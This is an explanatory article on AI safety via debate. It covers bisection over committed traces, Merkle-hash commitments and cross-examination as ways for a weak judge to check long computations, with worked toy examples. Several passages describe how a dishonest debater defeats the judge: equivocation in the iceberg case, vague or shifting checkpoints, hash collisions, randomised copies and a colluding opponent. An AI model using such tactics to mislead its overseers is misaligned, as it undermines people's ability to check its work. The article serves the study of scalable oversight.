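# Debating long computations and simulations by committing to a trace and bisecting the dispute

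## Checking a computation that is too long for the judge

Some computations run so long that the person relying on the answer cannot repeat them. One way to check such an answer is to have two parties debate it. One reports the result and the intermediate stages that led to it, the other looks for a mistake in those stages, and a judge with little time examines only the point where they disagree. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, have analysed games of this kind since the early 1980s. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have developed them, under the name of debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check in full.

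Suppose an astronomer simulates a small planetary system for a trillion one-hour steps, about 114 million years, and reports that the innermost planet is still in orbit at the end. The judge can work through a few steps but cannot rerun the whole simulation, which would take almost 32,000 years at one second per step.

Alice is the astronomer, and Bob is the opponent who disputes her result. The *state* of the simulation is everything needed to continue it from a given moment, which here means the mass, position and velocity of each body, and the time on the clock. A *step* is one application of the agreed rule that turns a state into the next state. The *trace* is the full sequence of states from the input to the result, and a *checkpoint* is the state that Alice claims for a named point of the trace, such as step 500 billion. Complexity papers mostly write "configuration" for a state, "transcript"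 for a trace and "verifier" for the judge. Some of them record less in the trace. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), it contains only the bit that a machine writes at each step.

Alice and Bob agree on the starting state. If every step in Alice's trace follows the rule, each state is right because the one before it is, so her final state is right too. If her final state is wrong, then at least one step must break the rule, and that step is no harder to check than any other. But the judge doesn't know where it is, and random spot checks are unlikely to find it. If a trace has a trillion steps and only one is wrong, a judge who tests a thousand steps at random has a one in a billion chance of hitting it. Bob has to lead the judge to the wrong step, usually by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch until one step is left.

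### What it means for the honest side to win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets up the dispute as a zero-sum game. Two agents see the same question, state their answers, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. Then a human decides which agent wins. For a long computation the roles are usually fixed, with Alice claiming a result and Bob disputing it. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, Bob has nothing to gain by letting a false claim pass.

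A strategy, in the sense of game theory, is a complete plan that settles what a player will do in reply to anything the opponent might do. A winning strategy wins against every opponent, including one with far more computing time. The "honest side" is whichever side has the truth with it, so Alice if her result is right and Bob if it is wrong. A good set of rules for the debate gives that side a winning strategy in both cases, and the two cases have names. Completeness means that Alice can defend a true claim against any opponent. Soundness means that Bob can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. In the notation of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, slightly simplified:

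x true ⇒ Pr[J(x, A, B′) = 1] ≥ c for all B′;  x false ⇒ Pr[J(x, A′, B) = 1] ≤ s for all A′

Here x is the claim, A and B are the honest strategies, and A′ and B′ are any strategies. J = 1 means the judge accepts the claim. The numbers c and s satisfy s < 1/2 < c. If the computation is deterministic, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. If it is randomized, a fixed gap between c and s is enough, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

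A single honest strategy B must work against every A′, so Bob doesn't need to know which dishonest strategy Alice is using. Some protocols have a weaker guarantee. The one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) guarantees only that for each dishonest Alice there is some Bob who beats her, and which Bob that is may depend on how she plays. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this weaker guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, while the stronger one holds for each question separately. They also expect the stronger guarantee to make training AI debaters more stable, but they don't test this experimentally.

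Completeness and soundness describe what a player *can* do. An Alice whose result is right but whose trace contains a slip can still lose, since Bob may find the slip. If Bob plays badly or has a reason to help Alice, soundness doesn't protect the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make this objection in *How to Avoid Debate*. They write that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic.

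Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they acknowledge that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. For an exact computation, it is at least easy to see how the claim could hold. Bob can run the whole computation himself, compare his states with Alice's, and find where they diverge. This takes him about as much computing power as it took her, which is fine if he has it available.

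### How hard the question may be

Complexity theorists sort questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, measured against n, the length of the written question. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and "exponential" means something like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. One question in NP is whether a school can fit its exams into three time slots with no student having two at once. Nobody knows a method that finds such a timetable quickly in every case, but checking a proposed timetable is easy.

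PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example from Irving and colleagues is a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps while its state stays small. The astronomer's case is similar. The question is short, since the number one trillion takes only forty binary digits to write down, and the state is a handful of planets, but the run is very long.

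NEXP is like NP except that the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The school timetable problem becomes an example if the school has 2ⁿ exams and, instead of a list of clashes, a short program that checks whether any two given exams clash. Even a finished timetable would then be too long for anyone to read.

Each of these classes contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

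Complexity classes give a rough measure of what a judge gains by listening to an argument. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle questions in P, and one who receives a proof from an adviser can settle questions in NP. If Alice and Bob instead take turns arguing, a claim is true if Alice has a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on down to something the judge can check directly. Irving and colleagues show that, with polynomially many turns and perfect play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Later work extended this to NEXP by adding cross-examination, in which the judge questions separate copies of a debater that cannot see the later course of the debate.

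Irving and colleagues call the classes an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their point is that, in theory, the debaters' ability limits what the method can settle, rather than the judge's weakness.

Many real computations also query an *oracle*, an outside source of answers that nobody can derive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mainly have human judgement in mind, but they also count search results and readings from a camera or sensor. For example, a program that reviews a contract might ask a lawyer whether the wording of each passage is acceptable, because no amount of computing can replace the lawyer's judgement.

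Oracles are a large part of the reason for having two debaters. Computer scientists know powerful ways to check a long computation with the help of a single untrusted party, but the main theorems behind them fail once the computation can query an arbitrary black box. Chen and colleagues explain why, crediting the point to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the result depends on every one of a great many oracle answers, a judge with only one party to help must check them all. With two debaters, the judge can wait for Bob to name the answer he disputes and ask the oracle only that question. Chen and colleagues do get single-party checking to work when the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers, or when the oracle has a simple algebraic form.

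### A dispute over one step of a program

This matters to AI developers because they train models partly on human verdicts about the models' work, and a person cannot reliably judge work that is too long to read. In a debate, the verdict on one narrow point serves as the training signal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. One model has written a large, complicated pull request, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the value by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to a function in a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and claims that the library function does something other than what the coding model says. The coding model cites the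 library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version installed in the production environment differs from the documented one. A human judge can then check which version is installed without understanding the whole pull request.

This thought experiment is useful partly because it is less tidy than the planets example. The two models agree on the input and most of the trace, but they disagree about the rule for one step, namely what the library function does. Nobody can compute the answer from the pull request, so the judge has to look it up, which is an oracle query in the terms above.

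The verdict is also narrow, because if the reviewer loses, the judge learns only that the function survived one challenge on one input. That is good evidence for the whole pull request only if the reviewer had the skill and the incentive to attack its weakest point. Irving and colleagues make a similar argument about the board game Go. A spectator can learn something about the opening move from a single game because two strong players each chose the best continuation they could find. The spectator would learn very little from a game between beginners.

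### What the simplest version assumes

The simplest version of the method, the one that fits the astronomer's trillion steps, rests on five assumptions. Each of them can fail.

- The step rule is exact. From the same state, Alice, Bob and the judge must all arrive at the same next state, down to the last digit.
- The input is agreed. The argument that a wrong result must contain a wrong step begins from a first state that nobody disputes.
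- The state is small enough to read. To check a step, the judge has to take in the state before it and the state after it.
- The steps are repeatable. The judge carries out the disputed step after the event, and has to get what Alice should have got.
- The opponent is able to find the error. The judge looks only where Bob points, so an error that Bob misses will stand.

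## Halving a disputed run until one step is left

Bob leads the judge to the broken step by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. Irving and colleagues sketch this game as a way to debate long simulations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues develop the sketch into a full protocol, with a proof and a count of the resources each side uses.

At every moment of the game there is one claim on the table, of the form "from state u, t steps of the rule lead to state v". At the start, u is the agreed input, t is the full length T of the run, and v is Alice's result. A round then goes like this:

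1. Alice gives a checkpoint m, the state she claims for the middle of the stretch.
2. Bob says which half is false: that u leads to m in t/2 steps, or that m leads to v in t/2 steps.
3. The half that Bob names becomes the claim for the next round.

When the stretch is one step long, the judge applies the rule once to u. If the result is v, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. In practical versions, a player who doesn't answer in time also loses.

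The protocol box in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' appendix has the two cases of the third move swapped, so play continues in the half that Bob did not accuse. Their proof works only with the order given here.

### A run of sixteen steps

The whole game fits on a page if the state is a single number. Let the rule be "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 17", or x → 5x + 3 mod 17, and let the run start from x₀ = 1. The true trace is

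1, 8, 9, 14, 5, 11, 7, 4, 6, 16, 15, 10, 2, 13, 0, 3, 1

so the true state after sixteen steps is x₁₆ = 1. Alice claims that it is 7.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Checkpoint Alice gives | Half Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ = 1 leads to x₁₆ = 7 | x₈ = 6 (true) | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | x₈ = 6 leads to x₁₆ = 7 | x₁₂ = 9 (false, should be 2) | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | x₈ = 6 leads to x₁₂ = 9 | x₁₀ = 15 (true) | 10 to 12 |
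| 4 | x₁₀ = 15 leads to x₁₂ = 9 | x₁₁ = 8 (false, should be 10) | 10 to 11 |

One step is now left, from 15 to 8. The judge computes 5·15 + 3 = 78, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Alice said 8, so she loses.

Bob could have lost this game in the second round by naming the half from 12 to 16. He might have been tempted to, because Alice's values at both ends, x₁₂ = 9 and x₁₆ = 7, are false. But 9 does lead to 7 in four steps (9, 14, 5, 11, 7), so Alice could have answered every later round with the values that follow from 9, and the judge would have found no error. Bob could have made the same mistake in the fourth round, because 8 does lead to 9 in one step.

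A false checkpoint need not make both halves false. In the second round Alice could give any of 17 values for x₁₂, but none of them makes both halves true. Giving 2 makes only the first half true, and giving 9 makes only the second half true. The remaining 15 values make both halves false. For instance, 6 doesn't lead to 12, and 12 doesn't lead to 7 because it never changes under this rule. If Alice gives any of those 15 values, Bob may name either half.

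### Why the honest player wins

That last fact holds for every deterministic rule and makes up most of the proof. Fᵗ(u) denotes the state that the rule produces from u after t steps.

Suppose first that Alice's result is false, so that Fᵀ(u) ≠ v for the agreed input u. Bob aims to keep the current claim false in every round. Suppose the current claim, that t steps lead from u to v, is false, and let m be whatever checkpoint Alice gives. If t/2 steps led from u to m and another t/2 steps led from m to v, the claim would be true. So at least one half is false, and Bob names a false one. The new claim is half as long and still false. After log₂ T rounds, it covers a single step with F(u) ≠ v, and the judge sees this by applying the rule once.

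Now suppose Alice's result is true. She gives the true midpoint, m = F^(t/2)(u), every time. Both halves are then true, so the claim stays true whichever half Bob names, and the last step passes the judge's check.

After every round, the claimed start of the disputed part still does not lead to its claimed end, but that start need not be a state of the true run. If Alice had given x₁₂ = 12 above, Bob could have chosen the half from step 12 to step 16 and argued about what follows from the state 12. He would still have won, even though the true run never reaches that state.

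In practice he can compare each checkpoint with the state in his own run, naming the second half if they match and the first half if they differ. In the example they match at 8, differ at 12, match at 10 and differ at 11, which gives the four choices in the table. With this method, the disputed stretch always begins at a true state and ends at a false one. This is more than the proof requires, but it avoids the trap in round two.

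The argument fails for simulations with random steps, where Fᵗ(u) is not a single definite state. It also gives Bob no usable strategy in long arguments where neither debater can find the false half.

### What each side spends

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (Theorem 5.1) consider a computation of T steps whose states have size S. They prove that an honest debater needs O(T log T) time, while the judge needs O(S log T) time and asks the oracle at most a constant number of questions. Here O(x) means "at most a fixed multiple of x".

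The debaters' factor of log T comes from the bookkeeping inside a single step, because the simulated machine has to keep track of its position in memory, which can take about log T binary digits to write down. The log₂ T rounds don't add this factor, because the number of steps an honest debater has to simulate is only proportional to T.

Alice runs the computation once, stores the trace, and reads her checkpoints from it. If she can't store a trillion states, she can recompute each midpoint from the start of the current stretch. This adds T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … steps, which is less than one more run. In the proof, Bob reruns both halves of every stretch, which takes less than 2T steps in total. He could halve that by running only the first half of each stretch, since if it is true, the second must be false.

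The judge does far less work. If the astronomer's system is a star with four planets, each state contains 36 numbers, seven for each body (its mass, three for position and three for velocity) and one for the clock. Narrowing a trillion steps to one takes 40 rounds. Counting the input and the result, the judge reads 42 states, or about 1,500 numbers, and works through one step of the simulation. The full trace would have 36 trillion numbers. When the state is the entire memory of a computer, the judge needs some way to avoid reading it.

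For comparison, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum's method, the best known for checking such a computation with a single untrusted party. The work it requires grows with S² rather than S, and whether that can be reduced is an open question.

The judge consults the oracle only if the one remaining step is an oracle query, so in the contract review the lawyer reads at most one passage. To find the true states, however, the debaters have to know or accurately predict what the lawyer would say about every passage.

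*Refereed Learning* (2025) shows how a judge who can easily do everything except query the oracle can manage with one query. The judge puts each oracle question to both debaters and uses their answer as long as they agree. The first time they disagree, the judge asks the oracle, learns which of them lied, and relies on the other one's answers from then on. This works if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and one debater is honest.

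Very long runs remain impractical for the debaters despite the theorem. Irving and colleagues allow T to be exponential in the length n of the question. If T is 2ⁿ, the game still has only n rounds and the judge's work stays modest, but an honest player would have to simulate 2ⁿ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want an honest player who can play in practice, so they consider computations of polynomial length. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade, in which debate works for debaters with limited computing power but solves a narrower class of problems.

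The judge does not need to read every checkpoint. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer a yes-or-no question, a judge can correctly decide a debate about it by reading at most log s + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, that is at most 43 bits. The debaters may have to write far more than the judge reads. The paper also shows that the number of bits read cannot shrink much further in general, because any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires on the order of log n.

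### Counting primes

The same game can settle a dispute over a count. Irving and colleagues give the example of π(x), the number of primes below x, where x = 2ⁿ. Testing one number for primality is quick even when it has hundreds of digits, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test.

Alice states π(x) and π(x/2), which commits her to a count of primes in the lower half of the range and, by subtraction, a count in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, because they add up to the total. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the range contains a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and otherwise only adds and subtracts.

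There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She correctly says that four are below 8, so she must defend three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob disputes that range. Alice then claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. The second count is right, because 13 is prime, but the first is wrong, because 11 is the only prime from 8 to 11. Bob disputes 8 to 11. Alice claims one prime in the pair 8 and 9 and one in the pair 10 and 11, so Bob disputes 8 and 9. She concedes that 8 is not prime, so she must claim that 9 is. The judge rejects this because 9 is 3 times 3.

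This is the simulation game for a program that goes through the numbers in order, tests each one, and adds 1 to a running total whenever it finds a prime. The program's state is just the number it has reached and the total so far, and π(x/2) is the checkpoint in the middle.

But nobody has to run that program. Irving and colleagues cite a method for computing π(2ⁿ) in roughly 2^(n/2) operations. For n = 100, that is about 10¹⁵ operations per count, which is a big but feasible computing job, whereas testing 10³⁰ numbers is impossible. Alice can use the fast method to produce every count she needs to defend the trace without computing it step by step, and Bob can use it to check her counts. The game only requires that the debaters can find the true checkpoints by some means and that the judge can check one step of the slow program.

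Debaters can argue over the average of a large data set in a similar way, with Alice stating the averages of smaller and smaller subsets until one item is left. Irving and colleagues count this as a weakness of debate as much as a use for it, because even a question this simple requires a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the data set's size. The debaters must also be able to compute the figures for each subset and describe the subsets in a way a human judge understands.

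### Splitting into more than two parts

Alice can give several checkpoints at once. If she cuts the stretch into c equal parts, Bob names a false part, and the proof goes through as before, since a chain of true parts would make the whole claim true. The number of rounds falls from log₂ T to log T / log c. For a run of 2⁴⁰ steps, slightly more than a trillion, the figures are:

| Parts per round | Rounds | New checkpoints in total |
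|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 |
| 16 | 10 | 150 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 4,092 |
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 2,097,150 |

Bob sends 40 bits in total with either two parts or sixteen. With two parts he sends one bit in each of 40 rounds, and with sixteen he sends four bits in each of 10 rounds. These bits are the address of the broken step. In the run of sixteen steps, he chose the second half, then the first, the second and the first. Writing 1 for the second half and 0 for the first gives 1010, which is binary for 10, the moment at which the broken step begins.

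Halving gives a judge who has to read every checkpoint the least to read, but it takes the most rounds, which matters when each exchange involves a wait. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system for having long computations done outside Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and those computers can check only very short computations. Each message in a TrueBit dispute has to go onto the ledger, so it helps to use more checkpoints per round and finish in fewer rounds. But the ledger has limited room for data, and beyond a certain point extra checkpoints bring little benefit.

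In TrueBit, Bob names the *first* checkpoint that differs from his own run, and the next round covers the stretch between that checkpoint and the one before it. As in the example, he must name the first one because a later stretch may end in a false state that follows correctly from the false state before it.

Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) prove in *How to verify computation with a rational network* that the number of rounds can even stay constant as the problem grows. If a computation takes nᵏ steps on an input of length n, one player publishes n^ε evenly spaced states per round, where ε can be any small positive number. Each round shortens the disputed stretch by a factor of n^ε, so about k/ε rounds are enough. With k = 3, ε = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the run has a trillion steps, and the players need six rounds with 100 states in each. If the input were a hundred times longer, they would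 still need six rounds, but with 1,000 states in each.

At the far end of this scale, one player writes out a whole trace and the other points to a single step. Jain and colleagues do this for matrix multiplication, where each entry of the answer is a sum of n products. They also swap the roles, so the challenger writes the trace and the player who gave the answer attacks it. Suppose Alice claims 28 for an entry that should be 2·4 + 3·5 + 1·6. Bob replies with the running totals 0, 8, 23 and 29. The judge checks that the list starts at 0 and doesn't end at 28. Alice then has to point to a wrong addition, and she loses because there isn't one. If her entry had been the correct 29, Bob would have had to end on some other number, so one of his additions would have been wrong.

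This takes two rounds, but Bob has to write out n + 1 totals. Jain and colleagues describe both options for another calculation, finding the remainder of a long number after division. The debaters can write out all the intermediate results at once, or they can search for the mistake interval by interval, which takes about 2 log n rounds but only short messages.

### One trace under attack, or two rival traces

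The games of Irving and colleagues and of Brown-Cohen and colleagues have only one trace, which Alice has to defend. Bob says "first half" or "second half" and never has to offer a result of his own. Blockchain systems more often have both players run the computation and compare their traces.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a version taken from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. The judge asks both players for their final state. If the states match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the judge guides the players through a binary search to find a step before which their states match and after which they differ. The judge then asks one player for the information needed to redo that step. That player wins if the result matches what they claimed, and otherwise the opponent wins.

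A different fact now holds in every round. *opML* (2024), which applies the method to machine-learning models, says that the players begin each round agreeing on the state at the start of the stretch and disagreeing on the state at its end. If their midpoints match, the dispute moves to the second half, and if not, to the first. Comparing Bob's true trace with Alice's false one narrows the sixteen-step dispute to the same step as before, from 10 to 11.

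This search requires no insight, because it depends only on whether two states are equal. It would end at a disputed step even if both players were lying. In the game with one trace, however, Bob can name the wrong half and lose a dispute that he should have won.

The comparison doesn't show that the winner is right. Suppose both players have 15 at moment 10, and Alice then claims 8 while Bob claims 4. The judge computes 10. Under Nehab and Teixeira's rule, if the judge has asked Alice to justify her step, she loses and Bob's false result stands. They guarantee that an honest player wins, so the guarantee doesn't apply when neither player is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed Delegation of Computation* likewise guarantees that the client learns the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. *Dave* (2024), a protocol for disputes among many claims, permanently eliminates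 any claim that fails a step check, but a claim that survives goes on to face others.

In a game with one trace, by contrast, a win for Bob tells the judge that Alice's 7 is wrong, or at least badly supported, but not that the answer is 1. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, but for any other question somebody has to propose a new result and defend it.

The two versions also differ in what Bob needs. To enter a rival trace, he needs a complete run of his own. In the other version, if Alice has fixed her entire trace in advance, Bob only needs to have spotted one broken step. He can guide the judge to it by always naming the half that contains it, even if he doesn't know the right result. This fails if Alice makes up her checkpoints as the game proceeds, because she can then repair the step he had in mind and put the error somewhere else.

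## How a debater is held to one version of the trace

Bisection works only if Alice's checkpoints refer to the same states after Bob chooses a half as they did before. The planet example meets this condition because Alice writes down 36 numbers and the judge reads them. But if the state is the memory of a large program, the judge can't read even one checkpoint, so Alice has to describe it more briefly. A brief description usually fits many states, so she can wait for Bob's choice and then say she meant whichever state makes her account of that half true.

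Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe how human debaters exploited this. Their team at OpenAI had people who understood a tricky physics question debate it before a judge who didn't, with 250 characters for each argument. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. No single meaning of "the iceberg" supports both steps, so the debater switched between two. If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, the debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone, which does displace more, and if the opponent denied that the tub overflows, the debater took it to mean the ice and the air together.

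The judge couldn't simply punish vagueness, because the honest debater was also vague when limited to 250 characters. The team also considered making debaters commit to specific claims early, but debaters can still choose later what their claims mean.

### Why asking for one digit stops working

Barnes and colleagues restate the problem for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and a single state is longer than the judge can read in the whole debate. Alice falsely claims that the machine goes from the known starting state A to a final state C, and she describes the middle state B only vaguely.

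In the first round, Bob needs only one question. Exactly one middle state follows from A. Suppose that exactly one middle state leads to C. These two must differ in at least one binary digit, because otherwise A would lead to C and Alice's claim would be true. Bob asks her for that digit of B. If her answer fits the state that follows from A, then B is not the state that leads to C, so the second half is false. If it fits the state that leads to C, the first half is false. (*Writeup* has these two choices the wrong way round.)

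The sixteen-step run of x → 5x + 3 mod 17 shows this on a small scale, if the judge may read only single binary digits. Alice claims that x₀ = 1 leads to x₁₆ = 7. The true middle state is 6, or 00110 in binary, and the only state that leads to 7 in eight steps is 0, or 00000. Bob asks for the third digit of x₈. Alice says it is 1, which rules out x₈ = 0, so Bob disputes the second half.

The disputed stretch now starts from a state that Alice has never fully specified. Eight states have 1 as their third digit: 4, 5, 6, 7, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Four steps later, these become 10, 6, 2, 15, 12, 8, 4 and 0 respectively. The only state that leads to 7 in four steps is 9, and no single digit separates 9 from all eight of these. Bob's best option is to ask for the last digit of x₁₂, since seven of the eight are even. Alice says it is 1. She can then truthfully say she meant that 7 leads to 15 if Bob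 disputes the first half, or that 9 leads to 7 if he disputes the second.

In this example, Bob can still get around the problem by asking for another digit, because a state has only five. But suppose a state has a billion digits and the descriptions at both ends of the stretch are vague. Exponentially many versions of the middle state may fit one end, and exponentially many may fit the other, even though no version fits both. Bob then has no guarantee of finding out which half is false with a polynomial number of questions.

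Even the first round works only if a single middle state leads to C. The example meets this condition because its rule can be run backwards, but most programs overwrite data, so many states lead to the same later state. Suppose 00 follows from A, while 01 and 10 both lead to C. If Alice gives 0 as the first digit, she may mean 00 or 01, and if she gives 0 as the second, she may mean 00 or 10. One digit may therefore not be enough to show which half is false.

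### Fixing a state with a hash

If the state is exact data, Alice can commit to it without showing it to the judge. She sends its hash, a short number that a hash function computes from data of any length. If she later presents a different state, its hash won't match. But to check this directly, the judge would have to read the whole state. A Merkle tree lets the judge check one cell of the state at a time.

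In a small example, the state has eight cells, and the toy hash h(a, b) is the remainder when 10a + 3b is divided by 101. Alice hashes the cells in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one number is left, the root of the tree.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Cells | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 |
| Hashes of pairs of cells | 33, 43, 77, 38 |
| Hashes of those hashes | 55, 76 |
| Root | 71 |

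Alice sends only the root, 71. If the judge later needs the sixth cell, she opens it by sending its value, 9, and the three numbers the judge needs to recompute the root, which are 5, 38 and 55. The judge works out h(5, 9) = 77, then h(77, 38) = 76, then h(55, 76) = 71. This matches the root she sent, so the judge accepts the 9. If she had sent 8, the same calculation would have given 74, 46 and finally 82.

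The judge can check a step in the same way. Suppose the rule changes the sixth cell from 9 to 4 and leaves every other cell as it was. The judge repeats the calculation with 4 in place of 9 and gets 62, 27 and 25, so the next state must have the root 25. If Alice changes the sixth cell correctly but also alters another one, her root will be different.

Bisection can then use roots as checkpoints. Bob builds the same tree over the states in his own run and compares roots instead of full states. Alice gains nothing by sending a random number that isn't the root of any state. Bob's root will differ, so the number becomes the end of the disputed stretch, and in the last round she has to show that some real state leads to the root she gave. Refusing to open that state wouldn't help her either, because it matches Bob's and he can open it himself.

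Alice can also build a tree over the roots of all the states in her trace. The root of that tree commits her to the whole trace before the first round, so if Bob has spotted a single broken step, he can rely on it staying in the trace.

Opening a cell takes one number for each level of the tree, or 30 numbers for a memory of 2³⁰ (about a billion) cells. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte numbers, so the judge reads 960 bytes and the cell itself instead of a billion cells. Blockchain systems for disputed computations use this kind of commitment.

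The toy hash also shows how the method can fail. The cells 5 and 9 hash to 77, but so do 2 and 19. Alice could therefore wait for Bob to choose, then open the sixth cell as either 9 or 19, and the judge would accept it. Such collisions exist for every hash function, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. *Collision resistance* is the assumption that nobody can find one with a feasible amount of computing. For SHA-256, a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. No one has published a faster method that works on the full function, or proved that none exists.

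A debater with unlimited computing power could find hash collisions, so hashes don't give the guarantee of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that the honest debater wins even against such an opponent. Hashes also fix symbols but not their meanings, so Alice could hash her sentence about the iceberg and still decide afterwards what "the iceberg" referred to.

### Questioning copies that do not know what Bob chose

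Barnes and colleagues' own solution is cross-examination, which suits AI debaters because they can be copied. Bob picks something Alice has said and questions a copy of her from the moment she said it. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate later turned to, so it can't tailor its answer to that part. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters. Bob may ask the same question perhaps ten times and quote whichever answer helps him most, and the judge reads only what a debater quotes.

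Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, with a language model, one can get such a copy by removing the later messages from the model's input. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate so far and then asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a dispute about primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". That is true if the range includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice, because it is also in the range below. The honest debater first asks what "between" means, and the dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the honest debater attacks the count of two. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the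 honest debater would have attacked the step that adds the two ranges' counts.

The same idea works for the Turing machine. Bob can ask copies of Alice, made at the start of the debate, for any digit of any state. Suppose that for each digit more than half of the copies would give the same answer. These majority answers together form a complete trace, even though nobody has written it down. If Alice's result is false, that trace contains a broken step, and Bob can bisect the trace as if she had published it.

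At the last step, only a few digits matter, and the judge can read them. If Alice states the digits her copies would usually give, the judge sees that the step breaks the rule. If she changes a digit, Bob asks new copies of her for that digit. Each copy has a better than even chance of giving the usual answer, so the chance that ten copies all fail to give it is less than one in a thousand. When a copy gives it, Bob quotes the contradiction and Alice loses.

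Alice might instead make her copies unpredictable, for example by having them answer at random. Bob can then ask several of them the same question and show the judge that they disagree. If ten copies each toss a coin to answer a yes-or-no question, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 512. A copy could also refuse to say whether a claim is true, but then Alice can't use that claim in her argument, because Bob can quote the refusal.

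Barnes and colleagues call their general argument "hand-wavy" and think that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. They also found the method promising in practice, but support this with examples rather than a measured comparison.

Bob has to know what Alice's copies would say, or he can't tell which half of her unwritten trace is false. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows. If Bob were a different model, he would have to find the differing digits by asking, which is impractical if the state is huge. Even an honest Alice needs her copies to agree with one another, which is easy for the digits of an exact computation but harder for the meaning of a word.

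People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues propose substitutes for copying in human debates. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer returns the debate to the point the question was about, the opponent confirms the answer, and they continue from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, each debater has a partner who waits outside the room and later answers the same question without knowing how the debate went. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the version with partners.

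Not all newer protocols include cross-examination. The 2025 prover-estimator debate protocol also drops direct counterarguments, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists restoring both to the protocol as an open problem.

### A game that may have no stable outcome

Under cross-examination, a dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with one another so that Bob can't show a contradiction, but she doesn't want Bob to predict their answers, because he could then find the flaw. If Bob is also a copy of Alice, he has access to anything her copies could use to coordinate.

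Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team will play paper. If its members choose at random, they will usually choose different moves and lose. Whatever the two teams do, at least one would do better by switching plans.

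An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. Nash's theorem guarantees one for every game with finitely many players and moves if each player randomises and changes plans independently. It doesn't cover teams whose members must randomise separately but can change plans together. Barnes and colleagues think that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, though they don't prove it, and they worry that training could therefore produce strange or unstable behaviour.

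This is consistent with the argument that Bob can beat a false claim. If he has a strategy that wins against everything Alice might do, he can keep using it. But training has to find that strategy, and while both debaters are still learning, each may keep adapting to the other's latest habits without either settling on a strategy.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

A computer with enough memory to hold one transcript can work out who wins an ordinary debate under perfect play by trying every possible debate in turn. So ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Cross-examination raises this limit to NEXP.

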